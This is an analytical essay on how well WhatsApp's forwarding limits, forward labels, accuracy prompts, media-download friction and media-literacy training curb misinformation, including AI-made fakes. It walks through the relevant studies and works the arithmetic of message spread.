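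In 2022 WhatsApp extended a similar restriction to every forwarded message. iMore's *WhatsApp is limiting how people forward messages to each other* described the rule while WhatsApp was still testing it. Guiding Tech's *Why Can't I Forward Messages on WhatsApp* explains that people can send a forwarded message to five chats at once, but only one can be a group. A message that nobody has forwarded yet can go to five groups at once.

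The main changes since then have been larger groups and communities, which make it easier to reach many people. The article on the Brazilian elections concludes that some of the earlier restrictions were "just for the sake of appearances".

### A count that only phones can read

WhatsApp can enforce these rules without reading messages because the app keeps a forward count inside each one. When someone taps "forward", their phone adds one to the count and encrypts it along with the message. The recipient's phone decrypts both. If the count has reached five, the phone displays the double arrow and lets the recipient forward the message to only one chat at a time. WhatsApp's servers deliver the message but cannot read the count.

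WhatsApp's forward count doesn't record who forwarded the message, according to WABetaInfo, so it wouldn't help a government identify the first sender. Because the phone enforces the forwarding limit, someone with an altered version of the app could in principle ignore it.

The count measures how many forwards led to a particular copy, not the number of copies. Suppose 200 members of a large group each forward a new video to a different chat. The video is now in 201 chats, but each forwarded copy has a count of one and carries only the ordinary "Forwarded" label. If instead one person sends a video to a friend, who forwards it to another friend, and so on, the seventh person sees "forwarded many times", although only seven people have had the video.

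The uncle in the ship example saved the video from a public app and sent it as a new file, so his relatives see no label. The aunt's old classmates see "Forwarded". The double arrow appears four forwards later, when the video is probably among people who have never heard of the family. Families near the start of a chain therefore get the least warning, even if the video later reaches thousands of groups.

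### How many people one action can reach

Forwarding a message to five full groups of 256 people reaches 1,280 people in one action, assuming nobody belongs to more than one of the groups. The table shows the same calculation for the other rules, using the largest group WhatsApp allowed at the time. The last three rows use the new limit of 1,500.

| Rule | Groups in one action | Largest group | Most people reached |
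|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Trial outside India, July 2018 | 20 | 256 | 5,120 |
| January 2019 | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| April 2020, "forwarded many times" | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Late 2026, not yet forwarded | 5 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Late 2026, forwarded one to four times | 1, plus four individuals | 1,500 | 1,504 |
| Late 2026, "forwarded many times" | 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

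Someone can now send a heavily forwarded message to more people in one action than they could send any message to in 2019. For messages that nobody has forwarded yet, larger groups have also cancelled out the earlier cut from 20 groups to five. The group size limit rose to 1,024 in 2022, and five groups of that size hold as many people as 20 groups of 256.

Few groups are close to full, though. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* reported that most Brazilian groups had about six people and that over 90% of messages were one-to-one. It also argued that someone would have to create more than 4,000 groups to reach a million people. That is roughly right for groups of 256, but a message can spread through groups that other people have already created. If one member of each group forwards it to five groups that haven't received it, it reaches 5 groups, then 25, 125, 625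 and 3,125. After five rounds, 3,905 groups have the message, and if they are all full, they hold about a million people.

Under the 2022 rule, if one member of each group forwarded the message to one new group, the chain would add only five groups a round and need about 780 rounds to reach the same total. But several members of a group can each forward it. The number of new groups per existing group is the number of people in each group multiplied by the share who forward the message and by the number of new groups each of them sends it to. A chain keeps growing while that number is above one and dies out if it stays below one.

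Suppose that 2% of people forward a video (an invented figure). In full groups of 256, that is about five people per group. If each sends it to five new groups, the number of groups reached grows about 26-fold each round and passes 1,000 in the third. If a cap limits each person to one new group, the number grows about fivefold and passes 1,000 in the fifth round, a delay of two rounds. In family groups of 14, the same cap would end the chain, because each family would pass the video to an average of 0.28 other families instead of 1.4.

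Even this overstates the cap's effect, because it applies to each forward, not to each person. Anyone can forward a message to one group, then go back and forward it to another. When the 2020 rule came in, MacRumors noted that mass forwarding was still possible but took much more repetitive effort. The rules also make no difference to the aunt, who only wanted to send the ship to one school class.

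The Indian chains that Liu and colleagues reconstructed date from 2023 and 2024, when all these rules were in force. False messages still spread to hundreds of groups, though the chains can't show how much further the messages would have gone without the limits.

### Simulating the limit of five

Melo and colleagues tested the limit by simulating rumours in a network of real groups. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through invitation links and collected messages for about two and a half months around each country's election in 2018 or 2019. The Indian data are by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and 362,739 people. They treated two groups as connected if they shared a member. This joined 93% of the Indian groups into one network, where two groups were about three steps apart on average.

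They then adapted an epidemic model. Everyone starts "susceptible". People become "exposed" when the rumour arrives in one of their groups and "infected" when they pass it on. In each round, two probabilities determine how many exposed people become infected and whether they share the rumour. Both were 10% in the main runs. An infected person could send the rumour to at most 5, 20 or 256 groups, depending on the run.

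The rumour took about 60 rounds to spread through the whole network, whichever limit applied. When the researchers varied how contagious it was, the lower limits slowed it about tenfold. In their conclusion, they wrote that a limit of five could slow the spread up to a hundredfold compared with a limit of 256. The effect was greatest in the large Indian network. They concluded that limits delay misinformation campaigns in public groups but can't block them.

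Part of that conclusion follows from the design. In the basic model nobody loses interest in the rumour, so in a connected network it must eventually reach everyone, even if people can forward it to only one group at a time. The researchers also ran a more realistic version in which the rumour died after a set number of rounds. With a limit of five, a rumour that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half the people, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly everyone. This is good evidence that a limit of five isn't enough to contain a highly contagious item. But they reported this version only for a limit of five, so the results don't show how many people the limit protected.

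A delay can also stop an item that people soon tire of. About 80% of the images the researchers tracked disappeared from the groups within two days. When they added realistic waiting times to the model, a rumour reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes under one set of timings, but took more than two weeks to reach 80% of the Indonesian users. An image that people forget in two days would fade in Indonesia long before it had spread that far, but in India, where the researchers found more automated, spam-like posting, it would have time to reach most of the network. A delay would also give fact-checkers more time to respond.

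The simulation doesn't cover WhatsApp's 2020 and 2022 rules, which came later. They may matter more than the limit of five, which makes no difference to someone who belongs to three groups. A limit of one group affects anyone who has at least two other groups to forward to. The simulation also leaves out private groups. Melo and colleagues argue that public groups are the backbone of misinformation campaigns and that members carry the material from there into private chats, but they had no data on that step. For a family, the most useful effect of a limit might be that a fake stops spreading in political groups before any relative sees it.

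### What WhatsApp counted

In April 2020 WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had cut total forwards worldwide by 25%. Later that month it announced that the one-chat rule had cut "highly forwarded" messages by 70% in about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020).

The 25% figure covers forwards of every kind, including prayers, jokes and baby photos, so the fall in false ones could have been larger or smaller. The overall fall might also have come from a small number of people. Suppose 70 people forward a message to one chat each and ten people forward it to nine chats each. A limit of five chats cuts the number of copies from 160 to 120, a fall of 25%, but affects only the ten people. This calculation counts sending a message to nine chats as nine forwards, but WhatsApp didn't explain whether it counts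 that as nine or one.

The 70% figure has a more questionable baseline because WhatsApp had reported a surge in forwarding in the weeks before the rule, as Tariq (2020) noted in *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%*. Some of the fall may have come from people calming down after the first shock of the pandemic. A comparison with a country where the rule started later would have helped separate this from the rule's effect, but WhatsApp didn't publish one.

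Still, the rule probably caused much of the fall. If everyone who forwarded these messages had been sending them to five chats, and then sent them to only one without forwarding them again, the number of forwards would have dropped by 80%. A 70% drop would mean that people had been sending them to about 3.3 chats on average, which is plausible for people who forward a lot.

Neither figure includes messages that people saved and sent again as new ones, which don't count as forwards and start again with a count of zero. Someone who saved a rumour and sent it to five groups would therefore contribute to the 70% fall while spreading the rumour just as widely as before. Two weeks may also have been too short for people to learn this workaround.

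Even a lasting fall of 70% would affect only a small part of what people send, since about 1% of the messages in the Uttar Pradesh collection had the "forwarded many times" label. The category that the company measured does not include a fake video that reaches a family after one or two forwards.

### Starting again from zero

Someone can save a video to their phone's gallery and send it from there, or copy the text of a message and paste it into a new one. The app treats the result as their own message, so it has no "forwarded" label and they can send it to five groups at once. The uncle did this with the ship video without meaning to evade anything, because he found it on another app.

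Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, looked for the effects of WhatsApp's forwarding limits in about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups that discussed Brazilian politics. They matched copies of the same media and found that 59% of the duplicates of content marked "forwarded many times" lacked that mark. They concluded that people can easily get around the limits.

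That 59% is a good measure of how often the label is missing, but not of how often people evade it. A copy early in a forwarding chain has a low count and correctly lacks the label, even if the same video has a count of five elsewhere. Other copies lack it because somebody saved the file and sent it as a new message, either to avoid the limit or because sending a video from their gallery was easier. All of the groups were political, so relatives may save and resend files more or less often than these members did.

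Organised campaigns have the most reason to learn how to get around forwarding limits, and they can share the work among many accounts. *From Fake News to Real Protests* (Kansaon, Melo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023. It found widespread coordination in the sharing of news messages, 26% of which came from misinformation sites. Some of the coordinated accounts helped to organise protests and attacks against the election result. A limit on what one person can do in one action is less of an obstacle to fifty people who each post the same image to a few groups than to someone who would have sent a rumour to everyone she knew if that had taken only one tap.

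AI-made variants also start with a forwarding count of zero. If someone generates a new version of the ship video, the app can't connect it to the old one, so the new version goes out without a label. But saving the old file and sending it again also resets the count and takes a few seconds, so AI adds little as a way around the forwarding limits.

Variants matter more for software that looks for copies of known files, because it would probably miss them. Someone could also make a hundred versions of a fake and send each to a few groups. If people forwarded each version no more than four times in a row, none would get the double arrow, although together they might reach as many people as one viral video. I know of no study that has counted such variants in private chats, and the messages in the two Brazilian studies mostly predate cheap AI video.

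### How people read the labels

When the double arrow does appear, few people take it as a warning. In September 2023, researchers on the Everyday Misinformation Project, which also produced Chadwick's interviews, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in the UK what the labels "Forwarded" and "Forwarded many times" suggest a message might contain.

According to the project, Meta intends the labels to signal that the original source is unknown and that the message might not be accurate, but only about 10% understood them that way. About half couldn't remember seeing the labels, didn't know what they meant or weren't sure. The most common misreading was that they mark viral entertainment, such as jokes and videos. Another 10% or so thought they mark content that is accurate, trustworthy, useful or relevant. The label could make a fake more convincing to these people, since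 they may assume that so many others would not have forwarded something false.

The 10% figure overstates public confusion about the label. "Forwarded many times" describes a message's history, and someone who reads it as "a lot of people have passed this on" has understood it. WhatsApp itself explained in 2020 that the double arrow shows that a message "did not originate from a close contact". It is also reasonable to associate the label with jokes and videos, because most of the viral messages in the donated chats were not false. The survey is stronger evidence that the label fails as a warning than that people misunderstand it.

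Older users were less likely to know the "forwarded" labels or how to interpret them, while younger users were more likely to misread them. People with less formal education were also less familiar with the labels. People who place a lot of trust in what they see on messaging apps were more likely to misread the labels, though they are the ones who most need a warning. People who often took part in larger groups of friends or workmates also misread them more often, even though they probably see heavily forwarded messages more often than most, so seeing the labels often doesn't seem to be enough to teach people what they mean.

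The survey measured what people think the labels mean, which may not predict whether they forward a labeled message. To test how the labels affect belief and sharing, researchers would need to show people the same messages with and without the label. They would also need to include messages that come from a relative. The label is supposed to remind people that a relative's message may have begun with a stranger, but they may notice only the relative's name.

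The project's researchers recommend that warnings state directly that a message may be misinformation, that companies publicise what the warnings mean, and that designs make people stop and think. WhatsApp could easily change the wording, but the new warning would also appear on every heavily forwarded prayer and recipe, since the phone has only the forward count to go by, and people might soon learn to ignore it.

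## Slowing people down before they view or share

Friction is a small delay or extra step that a design adds before someone views or shares something. It might make senders think about what a message contains, which forwarding limits don't do because they only restrict how many chats a message can reach in one action. For example, before the aunt forwards the ship video to her old school class, her phone could prompt her to say whether she thinks it is accurate. Her classmates' phones could show the video only after they tap to download it.

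Neither measure teaches people to recognise a fake. A question before sending can only help people who would have doubted the item if they had stopped to think. Media-literacy teaching tries to give people doubts they wouldn't otherwise have.

### Sharing without thinking about accuracy

Most people do fairly well at telling true headlines from false ones when researchers ask them about accuracy, but when researchers ask other people whether they would share the same headlines, truth makes little difference to the answers. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) attribute this gap to inattention, arguing that most people dislike passing on falsehoods but often aren't thinking about truth when they share. People scroll quickly, news appears among cat videos and family photos, and the screen shows how many others liked each post.

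Their model describes the value that a person expects from sharing an item:

value of sharing = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂C₂ + a₃β₃C₃ + …

F is how false the item is, and each C is another feature, such as how funny or exciting it is. Each β is how much the person cares about a feature, and it changes slowly if at all. Each a is 1 if the person is thinking about that feature and 0 if not. People can think about only a few features at once.

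Suppose the aunt can think about two things at a time (all the numbers here are invented). She weights avoiding falsehoods at 3, drama at 1 and having something to send her classmates at 0.5, and the ship video scores 1 for both drama and suitability. It looks rather doubtful to her, so F is 0.6. If she is thinking about the drama and her classmates, the value of forwarding it is 1.5, so she does. If a question makes her think about accuracy instead of her classmates, the value is 1 − (3 × 0.6) = −0.8, so she doesn't. But if the video is convincing enough for F to be 0.1, the value is 0.7, and she forwards it despite the question.

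Inattention can't explain all sharing. The person who posted the elephant clip to make fun of older viewers presumably knew it was fake, and partisans may share a false story because it helps their side. But much of what people send in a family chat is photos and small talk, where accuracy hardly matters, so relatives may be even less likely to think about accuracy there than on a feed.

### Accuracy prompts and the dispute over them

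An accuracy prompt is a short question or message that gets people to think about whether something is true. In the most common test, participants judge whether one neutral headline is accurate and then say how likely they would be to share others. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 experiments that their group had run on Americans between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines from 0.341 to 0.309 and had no reliable effect on the intention to share true ones.

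Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 10% fall in the sharing of false headlines and also as a 72% rise in discernment, the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. Both figures are correct. The rise in discernment is proportionally large because the gap was very small to begin with, at about 0.05, and it widened by about 0.04.

The dispute is mostly about the size of the effect. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) reported that a single question made discernment about 2.8 times as high. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the experiment with 701 people and found no effect. They then recruited 882 more, as their plan required. In the combined sample, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it. Chance alone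 would produce a result like this about 2% of the time, before correcting for having tested the data twice.

The studies also differ on how the prompt works. The original team predicted that it would reduce sharing of false headlines, but found that it increased sharing of true ones. Roozenbeek and colleagues found the predicted drop in sharing of false headlines, as did most later experiments.

Nobody knows how long the effect of a prompt lasts. Roozenbeek and colleagues found some signs that it was concentrated in the first few headlines. In the pooled experiments it was also strongest for the first four headlines, then held steady for the rest of the 20 to 30 that people saw. Pennycook and Rand don't expect a single prompt to work for long, and suggest that platforms rotate prompts so that people don't learn to ignore them.

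In the more representative samples, the prompts' effect grew with age, and over a 40-year age difference it grew by roughly the size of the average effect. But the prompts had no measurable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks, and someone forwarding a video while cooking dinner may be no more attentive than those participants were.

### Pausing to explain, and reading first

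Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tried a more demanding way to slow people down. She asked 501 Americans how likely they were to share political headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. About half first had to type an explanation of how they knew each headline was true or false. Their average rating for false headlines was 1.79, compared with 2.11 in the other group, while the two groups rated true headlines almost the same. Of those who gave explanations, 39% said they would be likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 57% in the other group.

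Typing an explanation lowered ratings by 0.42 points for false headlines people were seeing for the first time, but by only 0.22 for those they had already seen in the experiment. A pause may therefore help less when two other relatives have already sent the same clip. Few people would be willing to type an explanation every time they forward something.

A lighter version asks people to read before they repost. In 2020 Twitter began showing this prompt to people about to repost an article they hadn't opened on Twitter. It reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to repost. The figures don't show whether the articles people reposted were more accurate. An AI-made video usually has no article to open, so the equivalent would be a prompt to look at the original post. The uncle's family can't do that because he sent them a saved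 file.

Platforms can also prompt people to reconsider just before they share. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts on people who had already decided to share disinformation. After a prompt meant to distract them from their emotions, 66.3% still shared it, compared with 69.8% after a prompt to consider another person's perspective and 77.9% after existing types of nudge. Because everyone in this group had already chosen to share, the rate could only fall, and some people change their minds simply because they are asked again.

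*The Misleading count* tested social pressure instead, by showing next to a post's likes how many users had marked it as misleading. This made people slightly less likely to share misinformation, and it did better than an accuracy prompt in a British experiment. Such a count needs a large group, because in a family of fourteen everyone would guess who had marked the post.

### From surveys to real platforms

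Most of these results come from surveys that asked people what they would do. The tests closest to ordinary use have found smaller effects. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment in Facebook Messenger in which an accuracy prompt affected sharing, but warning flags and links to related articles did not. But the participants were answering researchers, not writing to relatives. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues ran accuracy prompts as ads shown to users who had recently shared misinformation, then tracked what they posted.

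| Test | Setting | Reduction in false or low-quality sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand | US surveys | 10% |
| *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic'* | Messenger, Kenya and Nigeria | 4.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Facebook, in the hour after an ad | 2.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | Twitter, over more than a week with three ads a day | 3.7% to 6.3% |

Pennycook and Rand also describe a Twitter test that used private messages. Automated accounts followed people who had shared links to two far-right sites, then messaged those who followed back, asking them to judge one headline. The quality of the news sources these people shared improved over the next 24 hours. Although the messages were private, the researchers measured public posts.

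Small reductions can add up along a chain. If a prompt cut forwarding by 10% at every step of the Indian trees that Liu and colleagues reconstructed, and the trees' depth stayed the same, a typical false item would reach about 480 groups instead of 770. With a 2.6% cut, it would reach about 690. Both estimates assume that the prompt keeps working on everyone in the chain, but the people who forward the most may respond to it least.

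### When the fake is convincing

Accuracy prompts reduce sharing most when a headline already seems implausible. In the 15 pooled experiments that allowed the comparison, Pennycook and Rand found a correlation of 0.77, out of a maximum of 1, between a headline's plausibility and the prompt's effect on sharing it. They warn that prompts won't help when most people believe the false item.

If people can tell AI-made pictures from photographs only 54% of the time, as in Pavão's test, asking them to think about accuracy will seldom change their answer. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that participants were less willing to share AI-made images they had identified as deepfakes. The ones they mistook for photographs would still spread.

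A prompt can also name a warning sign. *Good news or bad news?* tested a message telling high-school students that positive stories were more likely to be false. The students became less willing to share misinformation and, to a smaller extent, true stories. Before someone forwards a video, a messaging app could ask "Do you know who filmed this?", which they could answer honestly however good the fake was. But people also forward plenty of genuine videos without knowing who filmed them, and there seem to be no published tests of such prompts on AI-made video in private chats.

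### Three weeks without pictures, video or audio

The main evidence on slowing people down before they view media comes from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, recruited WhatsApp users through Facebook advertisements and paid them to take part. Of the 1,135 people they invited, 773 enrolled. One group switched off automatic media downloads and agreed not to open any images, videos or audio for the three weeks before the vote. The comparison group did this for only three days. Participants sent weekly screenshots of WhatsApp's storage use so the researchers could check that they had complied.

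After the election, the researchers showed everyone four true and four false news stories and asked which they had seen and which they believed. The group without media recalled fewer false stories, by 0.38 standard deviations, so the average person in that group recalled about as many as the 35th-lowest of a hundred people in the comparison group. They also recalled fewer true stories, but the drop was smaller. They were no better at judging which stories were true, and their political polarization and wellbeing didn't change.

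People who usually received political content on WhatsApp several times a day did become better at identifying false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, the researchers' presentation of the experiment, lists this comparison among the analyses they hadn't planned in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, repeated the experiment before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil, for four weeks instead of three. Some participants avoided media, while others kept to a daily time limit on WhatsApp. The preprint's abstract gives the limit as ten minutes, but the researchers' slides give it as five. Of the 2,426 people who enrolled, 2,220 completed the study. Both measures reduced exposure to misinformation and uncivil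 political talk, and also to political news. Political attitudes didn't shift. This time participants reported better wellbeing, especially those who spent more time on offline activities.

The researchers call these measures friction, but participants had also promised not to open media, and the researchers paid them and checked that they complied. Requiring only a tap to download would probably reduce exposure much less, because most people would tap. Neither experiment separated AI-made items from other items.

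### Whether unchanged beliefs mean little harm

The results are evidence against the idea that false messages in the last weeks of a campaign quickly change many people's politics. Participants saw noticeably fewer rumours during the weeks when rumours were most common, yet their attitudes stayed the same. Majumdar and colleagues point to similar results from experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

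But the studies could have missed small effects on belief. Suppose participants in Brazil saw 0.4 fewer of the four false rumours on average, and seeing a rumour leads one in ten people to believe it. They would then hold 0.04 fewer false beliefs each. If the number of such beliefs typically varies by about one between people, the averages of two groups of 386 would differ by about 0.07 by chance. Ventura and Tucker (2025) acknowledge in *Deactivation Experiments* that the Brazilian study had little statistical power. In the three-country study, with about 740 people per group if the groups were equal, the chance difference would still be about 0.05.

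Three weeks is also a short time to change anyone's beliefs. A man who has received stories about stolen elections for six years won't forget them when his phone stops downloading videos in September. He may also judge a rumour true the first time he sees it, because it fits what he already thinks.

Harm also doesn't always show up in average beliefs. If one person in a thousand loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, a survey of 773 people will probably include one victim or none. In *False and Misleading Information*, a review for the UK's Government Office for Science, Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe harms to individuals as the easiest to show, including financial losses from fraud and preventable deaths from false health claims. They also note that it is generally hard to persuade people of things that conflict with their beliefs, but the sinking ship and a voice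 that sounds like one's son don't conflict with anyone's beliefs.

WhatsApp messages from a trusted sender can change what people do. The Communication Initiative's *Countering Misinformation Via WhatsApp* summarises a trial in Zimbabwe in which a trusted civil society organisation sent its subscribers accurate information about Covid-19. Their knowledge improved, and fewer of them seem to have broken lockdown rules. These messages were true and came from an organisation, not a relative, but false messages might affect behaviour too.

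Cutting exposure can also remove useful information. VoxDev's *How does social media influence democracy?* describes an Indian experiment in which researchers added people to political WhatsApp groups before an election. About four weeks later, those people were better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who hadn't joined. Light users in Brazil may have got worse because, without WhatsApp media, they had less news to compare a rumour with.

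### Teaching people to spot fakes

The best-known trial of media-literacy teaching in a country where WhatsApp dominates found no average effect. During India's 2019 election, Badrinathan's team recruited 1,224 people in the state of Bihar and gave some of them about an hour of in-person training in how to check suspicious stories. Two weeks later, those with training were no better at identifying false stories, and the supporters of the ruling party among them had become worse at spotting those that favoured their side.

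Written tips helped Americans in the survey that Lyons and colleagues analysed, but have had mixed results in India. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) found that the tips improved discernment among well-educated Indians online but had no effect among people in a largely rural part of northern India. Tips and lessons may help least in places where many people have only recently come online.

Repetition may matter more than the first lesson. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* describes a trial in South Africa by Bowles, Croke and colleagues, who sent participants fact-checks every two weeks for six months, some as short texts and some as podcasts. The fact-checks came over WhatsApp, where people also get rumours. The researchers concluded that sustained exposure can make people less susceptible to misinformation. Baird and colleagues also conclude that warning people about manipulation techniques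 in advance works but wears off without reminders. They describe media literacy as slow to teach and unable to reach everyone.

The 2025 deepfake study tested lessons about AI-made images. People who took the lessons judged real photographs as accurately as people who hadn't, both immediately and two weeks later, so the training didn't make them more suspicious of real pictures. That matters in a family, where most pictures are real. But lessons about visible flaws will go out of date as generators improve, and a relative who learned to count fingers may trust a fake more because the hands look right.

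### What friction would cost a family

Survey experiments usually show people as many false headlines as true ones. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* tested feeds in which 12.5%, 20% or 50% of the posts were false. Even 12.5% is probably far above the share in an ordinary family chat. If 1% of what relatives forward is false, and a prompt cuts the forwarding of false items by 10%, the prompt would stop one false item for every 1,000 forwards it interrupted. With the smaller effect from Messenger, stopping one would take about 2,000 interruptions.

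An app could interrupt people less by prompting them only about messages marked "forwarded many times". In the Jharkhand village where 26% of such messages were false, 1,000 prompts would stop about 26 false ones. But few messages carry the mark, and the uncle's ship video would not be one of them.

The prompts would also interrupt people at bad moments. A woman forwarding the time of her father's funeral doesn't want to be asked whether it is accurate. Meta has described Brazilians using WhatsApp to talk to teachers about their children's grades and to get medical advice from doctors, and nobody wants those messages delayed. If the prompts appeared everywhere, people would soon dismiss them without reading them, even when the message was false.

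Holding back images, video and audio would have greater drawbacks. People would lose photos of grandchildren and voice messages, which some older relatives find easier than typing. The gain in wellbeing in the three-country study suggests that many people can manage without these for a month. But about a third of the Brazilians invited didn't enrol, and people who depend on family photos and voice messages had the most reason to decline. The experiments also can't show whether participants felt better because they missed political quarrels or because they spent less time on their phones.

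A narrower design would hold back only forwarded videos and let through whatever relatives send directly. Jenny would still get her photos without waiting, but she would also have received the video of the sinking ship, because the uncle didn't forward it.
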